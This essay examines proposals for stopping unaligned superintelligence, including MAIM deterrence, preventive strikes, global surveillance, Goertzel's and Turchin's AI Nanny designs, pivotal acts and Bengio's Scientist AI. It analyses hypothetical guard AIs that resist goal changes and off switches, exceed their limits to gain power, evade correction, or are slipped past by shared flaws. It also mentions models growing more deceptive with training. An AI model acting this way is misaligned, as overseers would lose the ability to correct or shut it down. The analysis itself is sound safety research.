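In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence, since a better algorithm may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, at many laboratories at once. Spying to monitor a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from an attempt to steal its technology.

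A government might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Either mistake could be disastrous. Each side also knows the other may attack if it suspects a breakthrough, which gives both a reason to attack first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence brings these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by pushing states to accept inspections. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, finds this circular. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would get them only after the threat had worked. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that MAIM is better than an unmanaged race, but that doesn't show it would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

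The second dispute is over where to draw the red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and it is hard to say what share would justify an attack. Abecassis adds that full automation is the last possible moment to react, and that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks.

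Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months to years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly what would count. If a state misjudges the line, it learns this from a mild first act of sabotage. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but it applies to AI only if both governments already regard AI research as a threat to their survival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the American think tank RAND in early 2026, Mazarr saw no sign that either government did.

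Critics also doubt that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Abecassis notes that developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model and spread their hardware across many sites. In the war games Abecassis took part in, the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries down but didn't stop them. The sample is small and the conflicts were imaginary, but the result fits the second row of the table, where the leader keeps racing unless it has a great deal to lose.

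Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If so, K in the game above is close to zero, and even a small chance of getting past the saboteurs is worth taking. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote this objection, reply that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They don't think any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected a strong response.

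MAIM works best if states deliberately leave their AI projects vulnerable. If the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to adopt the highest level of security. But weak security also makes models easier to steal, and a stolen model can end up with people whom nobody is deterring.

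The last dispute is about escalation. In 2018 the US declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of this kind to show that vague red lines can deter. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 declaration to show that a country considering sabotaging an American AI project would have to fear nuclear war. Both points are right, but the second weakens MAIM, because a country afraid of retaliation could be deterred from sabotage before its own threat deters the developer.

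MAIM's supporters would deal with this problem through a ladder of responses, from covert interference to open attack, so that a state can back down early. Cold War strategists faced a similar problem. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that nobody would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because the risk of Armageddon was so high. The US then looked for options short of all-out war. A ladder makes threats to take the first steps more believable, but it doesn't guarantee that states can stop before open attack.

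In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seems harmless. They think this could change if one side's AIs were visibly improving themselves rapidly. The US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many advanced chips, could also make an attack on data centres seem less extreme.

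The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If governments agree with him, they have less reason to fear a rival's success in building one, and so less reason to sabotage the attempt. A misaligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous, but fewer governments would be trying to stop it.

### What deterrence would buy

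Delaney assigns probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60% to the three steps of the argument, which multiply to about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays American AI by at least six months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, but with great uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be.

Even if MAIM worked, it would only delay dangerous AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to do so for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. MAIM also depends on superintelligence needing large, expensive sites. Better algorithms could let groups build superintelligence without a data centre worth threatening.

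MAD has lasted longer, but its record is weak evidence about the very long run. The US and its nuclear rivals have avoided nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through those 77 years without a nuclear war would have been 46% (0.99⁷⁷). At the same rate, the chance of lasting 500 years is below 1%. Rendall and colleagues consider it nearly certain that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail.

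Some analysts would rather reduce the temptation to attack. Mazarr proposes that the US and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and explicitly does not try to slow AI down. These plans might prevent a war, and Mazarr has reason to prefer them because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. But well-protected projects are harder to stop, which makes matters worse if one of them is about to produce something that nobody can control.

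### The record of prevention by force

States have attacked other countries' weapons programmes before, and the results help to settle whether sabotage stops a programme or only postpones it.

| Action | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Disputed, from several years to none | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| Israel bombs a reactor in Syria, September 2007 | Apparently permanent | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
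| Stuxnet, a computer worm, damages Iranian centrifuges; discovered in 2010 | 18 months to two years, according to US officials; sceptics thought much less | Iran went on to install more centrifuges |
| Israel and the US bomb Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | A few months in an early US intelligence assessment; one to two years in a later Pentagon estimate | Iran cut back its cooperation with inspectors |

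Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor used to be the standard example of a successful preventive strike. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, studied Iraqi sources and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. After the strike, Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to a hidden programme that used a different method, and by 1991 Iraq was getting close to a bomb. Defeat in the Gulf War and years of intrusive inspections finally ended the effort.

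Stuxnet, widely attributed to the US and Israel, disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Abecassis estimates was only 11% of those it could have affected. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that Iran's ability to enrich uranium kept growing despite the attack. After the strikes of 2025, inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iraq and Iran both became harder to monitor after they were attacked, which is a serious problem for an arrangement that relies on seeing what a rival is doing.

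The attackers in these cases were also much stronger than their targets, none of which had nuclear weapons. The US considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An American strike on Chinese data centres today, or a Chinese strike on American ones, would be far riskier than any case in the table.

Delaying a dangerous AI project by force is useful, but if research continues elsewhere, the attacker's next target may be much smaller and harder to find. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed between threefold and sixfold a year, then after a two-year delay the same AI would take between a ninth and a thirty-sixth as much compute to build. Uranium enrichment has also become easier over the decades, but much more slowly.

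Force therefore works best when the attacker can attack as often as necessary and keep inspectors in the country between attacks. A power that could do this in every country would dominate the world.

### One police force for the whole world

Bostrom sets out the case for such a power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that people have not yet drawn one mainly to luck, and they have no way of putting a ball back.

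Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would destroy civilization if they could. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

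| Type | Bostrom's label | How it leads to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Small groups can cause mass destruction cheaply, and a few of them want to |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states can cause mass destruction and have an incentive to do it |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people each do a little harm, which adds up |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | People set off the disaster by accident, because the technology has a hidden danger |

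An unfriendly superintelligence best fits Type-0, since its builders would expect it to obey them. Researchers have warned of the danger for decades, but a developer who doesn't believe the warnings behaves much like one who has never heard them. Competition between the US and China adds a Type-2a problem, because each may think it safer to build first. If better algorithms let anyone train a superintelligence on a handful of chips, the problem becomes Type-1, because a few people would build a dangerous one, carelessly or on purpose.

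Global governance could stop states from racing, but stopping small groups takes what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to step in before they act. The police would also have to be extremely reliable. If 1,000 groups tried to build a dangerous AI and the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be only 37%.

Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software examines the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send help or the police. The software blurs intimate images, and the system can hide people's faces and names until investigators need them. Bostrom estimated that the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

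The political risks of the system would clearly matter more than its expense. Bostrom chose Orwellian-sounding names for it and did not recommend building it. He warned that intensive surveillance and strong global government could help a despot, let majorities persecute minorities, and make a bad regime very hard to remove. He also considered it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He suggested, among other things, developing the means of policing in advance and holding them in reserve in case someone invents a technology that would by default destroy civilization.

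A regime aimed only at superintelligence could begin with much less surveillance than Bostrom's panopticon. While a dangerous AI still needs thousands of chips, the police can watch data centres and chip factories and leave everyone else alone. But within a decade better algorithms could reduce that number to about 16, and the police would then have to watch anyone who owned a few powerful computers. A permanent ban could therefore eventually require surveillance close to the panopticon.

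It is also unclear how any state would gain such power. The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that advantage to stop the Soviet Union from building them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that it might be better to develop AI in a way that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilize the world if coordination were about to fail catastrophically. But nuclear weapons protect the other great powers from domination, and the usual story of how one state might overcome that protection relies on superintelligence. This is a problem for Hobson's question, because a state that builds a superintelligence to police the world has to solve alignment first. The plan would avoid this problem if something weaker were enough, such as the limited AI of the next section.

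The great powers could also agree to create a world police force. This would avoid a war of conquest, but it would require consent, which the use of force was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When the enforcer is the danger

A world police force strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also stop every attempt to replace it. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this risk in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), and argued that two main problems kept the totalitarian regimes of the 20th century from lasting. They had trouble with succession, because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less committed to the system. They also had freer and richer neighbours, who could defeat them in war or show their people that life could be better.

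New technology might solve the first problem for a dictator, through better surveillance, drugs or genetic selection that make people more obedient, or medicine that keeps the ruler alive. A world government would solve the second, because it would have no neighbours. Caplan guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered the guess to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if the number fell to one.

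These numbers are only one economist's intuitions, but they illustrate the trade-off. Moving from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of totalitarianism. Someone who thinks a thousand years of totalitarian rule would be as bad as extinction should support a world government only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least that much. People who put the danger from superintelligence at 50% might accept this trade, while people who put it at 5% should refuse. Caplan suspected that endless totalitarianism might be even worse than extinction, in which case the reduction in extinction risk would have to be larger still.

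A regime that bans superintelligence would be especially easy to abuse. It would need secret intelligence and powers to act before anyone had done any harm, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a suspect had been close to building something deadly. A government could raid its opponents' computers and claim that it had prevented a catastrophe. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with senior national security figures conducted for OpenAI, found widespread worry that authoritarian governments would use AI for pervasive surveillance, suppressing dissent and concentrating decisions in fewer hands. The same tools would be useful for enforcing a ban.

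Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power even more than their treaty. If the winner of the race can control its superintelligence, a handful of people may gain an army and a workforce that never disobey. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. If the winner can't control the superintelligence, it takes over instead. Under the treaty, inspectors would mostly count chips, and two rival governments would each monitor how the other used the system.

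This is a convincing defence of a temporary ban on large training runs, but a less convincing defence of a permanent one. The inspectors would need more power as dangerous AI became cheaper to build, and a race is the alternative to a ban only while people still want to race. The reply also assumes that the two governments remain rivals. If they found that they both benefited from keeping everyone else weak, they could run the system together to do that.

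Most checks on abuse would also weaken enforcement. The MIRI draft, for example, lets the United States and China each veto surprise inspections, which stops either country from misusing them but also protects cheats. A larger council that votes by majority would be harder for one country to capture, but slower in an emergency. Bostrom imagines using software and people to watch the panopticon's officers for signs of abuse, which would help against a corrupt officer but not against the government that appoints the watchers.

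Caplan's argument most strongly supports keeping many independent countries as a check. MAIM does this better than a world police force, because each great power keeps the means to resist the others. But it also carries a danger of war, and a chance that a dangerous AI gets built while governments argue about whether to attack the project.

Governments could also make the enforcers' powers expire every few years unless officials win support for renewing them. This suits a delay, because people can end the regime once somebody has solved alignment. If nobody ever solves it, letting the powers lapse would always be dangerous, so voters might keep renewing them even after the enforcers had begun to abuse them.

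## Could a limited AI police the world?

Goertzel's AI Nanny is a proposal to have a limited AI police the world, since a machine need not grow old, take bribes or favour one country. A limited AI is one whose makers have restricted its scope, freedom to act or ability, so that it is not a general superintelligent agent. The hope is that it could block unfriendly superintelligence and still be much easier to make safe than a friendly superintelligence.

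### Goertzel's design

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, adds robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings to the Nanny's worldwide surveillance and force of robots. The Nanny would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve a set of goals that its programmers had written down. Under those goals, the Nanny would:

- strongly resist changing its own goals
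- strongly resist any rapid change to its own intelligence
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers
- prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoid doing anything with results that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
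- stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

Goertzel's argument for building a Nanny has five premises. Nobody can realistically halt technological progress. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill. People also become less able to spot such groups in time. A Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good "Singularity", when machine intelligence rapidly grows far beyond human intelligence. Holding back new technology permanently or for a very long time would be undesirable.

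The last premise explains the 200-year limit, which means this Nanny would only delay the Singularity. Goertzel suggests that people could launch it again for another couple of centuries if nobody had solved the hard problems by then. His follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever, which is the only version that could substitute for friendly superintelligence.

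The Nanny is also less limited than it sounds, because it would be a superintelligence. Goertzel wants it to be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but he suggests the gap between humans and apes as a rough guide. A machine that far ahead would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly everything. If it were safe, it would be close to the friendly superintelligence that Hobson excluded, though with a narrower job.

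Somebody would also have to put the AI in charge. Goertzel accepts that this would take either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party installing the Nanny without asking the others. Turchin and colleagues suggest that most countries might join peacefully and force the rest to accept it. They think governments might give up that much sovereignty if an early self-improving AI failed spectacularly, or if a computer virus that used some AI wrecked infrastructure in many countries.

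The builders might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replies that they would have a good reason not to, because anyone who suspected a secret password might kidnap and torture them for it. This is a weak safeguard. The essay's other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is better, but it would also publish much of what a rival would need to build a similar machine without the restrictions.

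### Is a safe Nanny easier to build than a friendly AI?

The main objection, made by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in 2012, is that programming a safe Nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI, according to LessWrong's entry on the Nanny. If so, building a Nanny would not avoid the alignment problem.

Goertzel had already heard the stronger claim that the Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI, and found it wholly implausible. A friendly superintelligence would have to keep the same goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, whereas the Nanny would hardly redesign itself. This difference is real, but it covers only part of the Nanny's job, which the table divides into five tasks.

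| Task | Ability it needs | What its aims have to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a dangerous project | Understanding AI research nearly as well as those doing it | It must report honestly, though people can correct some mistakes |
| Stopping the project | Anything from cutting off power to defeating an army | It must care about the harm it does, even when nobody can resist it |
| Staying within its limits | Very little | It must not look for indirect ways to gain power |
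| Accepting correction | Understanding what people mean | It must allow changes that work against its present goals |
| Stepping down | Perhaps judging a successor more intelligent than itself | It must give up power when it should, to a safe successor |

An AI guard can be fairly bad at recognizing dangerous projects and still be useful. Suppose it examines a million training runs a year, ten of them forbidden. If it catches 99% of the forbidden runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about ten are real. Human inspectors could check that many sites in a year, so the guard would only have to report what it found and could leave them to decide what to do next.

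New ideas are harder to police than large training runs. The guard might need to know almost enough to build a superintelligence before it could recognize that an unfamiliar method leads to one. Goertzel expects the Nanny to manage because it would be far more intelligent than the people it watches, like a bright person supervising a room full of chimps. That advantage disappears if the people have an AI as capable as the Nanny. Even so, the objection mostly fails for this task, because a guard that only raises alarms must report honestly but doesn't need to fully grasp human values.

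To stop a forbidden run at a declared data centre, the Nanny only has to cut off the power, and if it is mistaken, the owner loses a few days' work. Stopping a state that hides its project underground and defends it is much harder. The Nanny would need weapons, military plans that the state's generals could not counter, and sound judgement about how many lives it may risk.

Goertzel would forbid the Nanny from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. To follow this rule, the Nanny would have to predict how billions of people would judge future events, so it would need much of the understanding of human values that a friendly AI needs. The rule would also let it crush a minority whenever most people did not mind. The objection therefore holds for a Nanny that has to fight, but it is much weaker for one that only switches off sites whose owners have agreed to inspections.

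Goertzel's Nanny is also meant to abolish disease, death and scarcity. That work would involve it in nearly every part of human life, where a misunderstanding could do enormous harm. A Nanny built only to prevent superintelligence could leave the work to people.

**Staying within its limits.** Goertzel sees no reason for the Nanny to turn selfish. He argues that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals would not automatically exchange them for others. That is a good reply to the fear that the Nanny will change its goals. But the Nanny might exceed its limits to serve the goals it already has, since more intelligence and resources would help it catch dangerous projects.

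Goertzel responds to a version of this worry from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro by arguing that it applies mainly to machines competing with rivals of similar strength. The Nanny would have no such rivals. But extra resources are useful even without rivals, and since the Nanny's main job is to prevent any from appearing, it would always have a reason to increase its advantage.

The Nanny's programmers would also have to define its limits exactly. Goertzel's rule covers only rapid changes to its intelligence. If the Nanny's computing power grew by 5% a year, it would have about 17,000 times as much after 200 years (1.05²⁰⁰). People could set a fixed limit on its hardware instead, but they would have to enforce it against a machine that controls the robot factories.

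Goertzel also assumed that programmers could write the goals into the machine. He conceded that restricting an AI might be harder if it closely copied the brain and its designers poorly understood how it worked. Today's leading models are neural networks that get their behaviour from training, so they are closer to this harder case. The objection holds for this task, except that the Nanny would not have to keep its goals through repeated redesign.

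**Accepting correction.** Resisting changes to its goals protects a machine from tampering, but also makes it harder to repair. Goertzel included open-mindedness among the Nanny's goals for this reason, but admits that the Nanny might misread that goal too. Its goal of preventing technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals makes the problem worse, because an off switch is such a technology. Goertzel also raises the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

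A machine is corrigible if it reliably lets people change it, even when it calculates that the change will make it worse at its present goals. Corrigibility may be easier to achieve than friendliness, because nobody has to specify everything that people value. But nobody knows how to guarantee it in a machine more intelligent than the people correcting it. The objection is strongest here, because a method that guaranteed corrigibility would also let people fix their mistakes in building a friendly superintelligence, which would make the attempt much less dangerous.

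Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny has to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, but its listed goals don't require that AI to be friendly. If nobody had solved alignment by then, an obedient Nanny would hand the world to the kind of machine it was meant to prevent. If it had to wait for a friendly successor, it would need to judge the aims of something more intelligent than itself, which is the alignment problem again. People could judge the successor themselves and tell the Nanny to step down, but this works only if the Nanny accepts correction.

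A permanent Nanny never has to choose a successor, but it has to keep working. For a 90% chance of lasting even 200 years, its annual failure rate must be at most about 0.05%, less than a hundredth of the rate implied by Lifland's estimate for an international deal on AI. Software does not lose interest as governments do, but a single flaw could affect every copy of the Nanny at once.

Muehlhauser and Salamon are therefore largely right about the machine Goertzel described. It would be very hard to build safely because it would be so powerful and no one would have the authority to correct it. Most of their objection does not apply to a system that looks for dangerous projects and leaves the rest to people.

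### Surveillance by narrow AI

*Narrow AI Nanny*, which Turchin wrote in about 2018, proposes a guard of that weaker kind. Turchin assumed that nobody could make a safe self-improving superintelligence, and that only AI could watch the world closely enough to prevent an unsafe one. AI would therefore have to both exist and not exist. Turchin resolves this contradiction with narrow AI, which beats people at particular jobs, such as breaking codes or finding patterns in huge databases, but has no general intelligence. An early example is the machine that Alan Turing designed to help break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It could do only that job, but it gave the Allies a great advantage.

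The plan has four steps. A state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all other states, and knows it. It uses the advantage to take over the world. It sets up a global "AI Police" to watch for unauthorized AI research and other threats, such as biological weapons. Finally, it bans advanced AI or develops it slowly by some safe route. Turchin thought this would most likely start in an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, such as the US National Security Agency, which already had the data, the money and the mathematicians.

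The AI Police would have monitoring tools in every research centre capable of dangerous work. They would also look for early warning signs in people's behaviour, much as the police in New Orleans used Palantir software to identify possible criminals from their social media activity. Turchin describes this as what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. The hardest blind spot to remove might be the people running the system, since they would not be monitoring themselves.

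Turchin calls the plan potentially dangerous and immoral, and does not recommend it. The advantage might last no more than a year, so a government would be under pressure to act before it was sure of winning, and a misjudgement could start a world war. The winner would probably pursue national or sectarian aims and might keep neglecting AI safety. Its officials might also use the system to enrich themselves.

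This version needs much less alignment, because the software has no goals of its own that could be wrong, and people decide how to respond to each alarm. But those people would also be the ones who stop anyone building a dangerous AI, and nobody could correct them or make them step down. Goertzel's hardest problems would then apply to a government, and the result would be the world police force described in the previous section, with better tools.

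The plan also relied on narrow AI staying well ahead of general AI, as Turchin believed it was in 2018. In 2026 the most capable systems are general. A world government that used only narrow AI might miss a danger that a general system would detect. Turchin admits that if the government adopted more advanced AI, it would face the control problem again.

### A human mind as the guard

In Turchin's other proposal, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, the guard still has general intelligence, but it is an upload, an emulation of a person's whole brain. Alignment is hard partly because one agent has to pass its values to another that is built very differently, whereas an upload already has human values and common sense. People know how human minds tend to go wrong, and they could test the upload before giving it any power. A serious fault would probably not kill everyone the first time they switched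 it on.

An upload would also find it hard to improve itself. Turchin expects its code to be tangled and about 10¹⁵ bytes long, far more than its human-sized working memory could hold. Running it 1,000 times faster would multiply its performance only by roughly the logarithm of 1,000 (3 in base 10).

Turchin imagines a volunteer who trains for years in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and who does not mind being copied, restarted or switched off. Doctors would then end the volunteer's life and scan the brain to create an upload. Narrow AI would record the upload's thoughts, keep its emotions within bounds, check for mental illness and prevent unauthorized copying. A council of several different minds might be safer than a single ruler.

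An upload does best on the tasks that need an understanding of people. It could see why a rule exists, and would know without being told that an order to prevent superintelligence is not an order to kill all the programmers. It does much worse on accepting correction and stepping down because, according to Turchin, people dislike being switched off, tend to abuse power, and may rebel if they feel like prisoners, as an upload with no body and no friends might well feel. Choosing the right person is also difficult, since someone who seems ideal could be a psychopath who is good at pretending.

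The narrow AI around the upload is supposed to deal with these faults, but whoever controls a system that edits a ruler's emotions also controls the ruler. If nobody controls that system, the world has a dictator who never ages, so Caplan's problem of succession never arises. If the controls work, the volunteer may be a slave, an ethical problem that Turchin raises but does not resolve.

Brain scanning is far behind AI, so there may be no time for any of this. Turchin suggests training an artificial system to act like a chosen person instead. But imitating someone's behaviour might not reproduce the values behind it, and Turchin concedes that a model of the brain that was too simple and effective would be the kind of AI the plan is meant to prevent.

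### One act instead of a permanent guard

Some researchers have hoped that a limited AI could end the danger with a single action, so that nobody would have to trust it for centuries. LessWrong's entry on the "pivotal act" defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use it for an event that settles the outcome in humanity's favour or greatly improves the odds. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% would count, but raising it from 50% to 51% would not. The definition is deliberately strict because roundabout arguments can make almost any research seem relevant to saving the world. Hobson's mathematical oracle does not qualify, since nobody has found an obvious way to save the world by learning which theorems are provable.

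One example that passes is an AI that can build a brain scanner but cannot model human minds in much detail. People use it to upload 50 researchers and run them 10,000 times faster, so the researchers could do a century of alignment work in less than four days. Under Turchin's logarithmic rule, the same speed-up would be worth only a factor of 4, so the benefit depends heavily on whether thinking time is what alignment research lacks.

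MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, by Yudkowsky, argues that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. The usual example there is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. Yudkowsky does not propose doing this, but thinks it slightly overstates how powerful an act would have to be to stop everyone else from building a deadly AI. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the leading developers hold back, others will catch up. Two years after the first developer is able to destroy the world, perhaps five more will be.
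2. A harmless AI does not stop them. A sponge is perfectly safe too, and owning one prevents nothing.
3. The other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. If human ability were enough, people could do it now. The AI therefore has to do things that people could not work out for themselves.
4. Such abilities do not stay confined to one task, just as nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that could destroy every GPU could do many other things, including killing everyone.
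5. Its makers cannot practise. They have to train it where it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour carries over, and the first serious failure may be the last.

An AI like this, like a nuclear reactor, would be safe only as long as its safeguards kept working. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but thinks present methods will not achieve even that.

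The argument is convincing about acts that overpower everyone else. Its third step is less convincing as a general rule, because people fail at some jobs for lack of labour rather than intelligence. No government could hire enough inspectors to read all the code that runs in every data centre, but many copies of a fairly modest AI might manage it. If that made a treaty verifiable, a weak AI would have done something close to a pivotal act. But it would work only where governments let the inspectors in, and Yudkowsky has in mind a world where they refuse.

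Burning the GPUs would not be a lasting solution either, because manufacturers could rebuild the factories, perhaps within 10 to 20 years. The AI would then have to destroy the chips again, and an AI that keeps running to do that is a Nanny. The uploaded researchers avoid the problem only if they solve alignment and somebody then builds a friendly superintelligence, a future that Hobson set aside. A pivotal act may be a good way to end a delay, but it is hard to see how one could replace a lasting safeguard.

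In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Critch agrees that humanity may need to change direction sharply, but thinks many people and institutions should share the work. Critch had already argued that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A laboratory that intends to shut down all the others by force has to hire people who will accept the plan, and they may come to distrust outsiders and then one another. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a rival can respond. Competitors who learn of the plan have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks.

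Turchin and colleagues warn that a state might even launch a nuclear strike to stop the creation of an AI designed to disable that state's projects. They compare this to the strategist Herman Kahn's view that building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack.

Critch would rather have laboratories show neutral outsiders what their systems can do, so that governments see the danger and regulate it. Critch also thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to use them. This would keep the decision with institutions that people can hold to account, at least in democracies.

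Yudkowsky's side can fairly ask what happens if governments are not persuaded. Critch offered an "AI immune system" as an example of a change that needs no politically unthinkable step, but Yudkowsky replied that it would need one. A commenter summarizing the dispute suggested that perhaps nobody could yet name a strategy that avoids such a step. Critch is more persuasive about the harm secret plans do than about what should replace them.

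### What changes with the AI of 2026

The AI systems of 2026 can read code, messages and computer logs on a scale that no human staff could match, so the Nanny's surveillance role looks much more practical than it did in 2011. But they are not yet reliable enough to work as guards without human checks. AI surveillance would also be easier to abuse, because a government would need far fewer human spies.

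More guards improve reliability only if they make different mistakes. If three independent guards each miss 10% of forbidden projects, all three would miss only 0.1%. Three copies of the same guard would still miss 10%, and anyone who found a way past one could get past them all. Guards from different companies would share fewer flaws, but they might still learn from much of the same text by similar methods. If a guard is watching a copy of itself, it may also share whatever fault made the copy dangerous.

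A permanent guard would also have to keep up with the projects it monitors. As algorithms improve, covert projects will have better AIs to help them hide, and today's guards will start to miss some of them. Engineers can replace the guard with a more capable one, but they will have to verify again that it reports honestly and accepts correction, and each new system will be harder for people to check. The replacements could stop if research stopped everywhere, but a guard that was falling behind would be unreliable at detecting whether research was continuing in secret.

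## Could AI that only predicts and advises give the benefits and the protection?

A guard would be easier to trust if it could only answer questions. Hobson's mathematical oracle worked this way, but an oracle that could also answer questions about medicine, engineering and the behaviour of other AIs would be far more useful. It might provide much of what people hope to get from superintelligence, and warn them when another system was about to do harm.

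### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

The most developed design is "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. A team led by Yoshua Bengio, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The team argues that a machine can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would be as intelligent as its makers could make it, but it would have no goals and could act only by stating probabilities.

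The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the data and gives each one a weight:

weight ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is how probable the theory makes the data. The prior favours simple theories. It halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory that takes ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

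P(answer) = sum of [weight × P(answer if the theory is true)]

The averaging is for safety. When several theories fit the data equally well, ordinary training can settle on one and ignore the rest. If an ignored theory implies that some action is deadly, the AI's predictions will leave out that risk.

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the average. Given the prior and the data, each properly posed question has only one correct probability. Bengio and colleagues expect the network's answers to get closer to that probability with more computing power. They contrast this with experiments in which ordinary models became more deceptive as developers used more computing power to train them.

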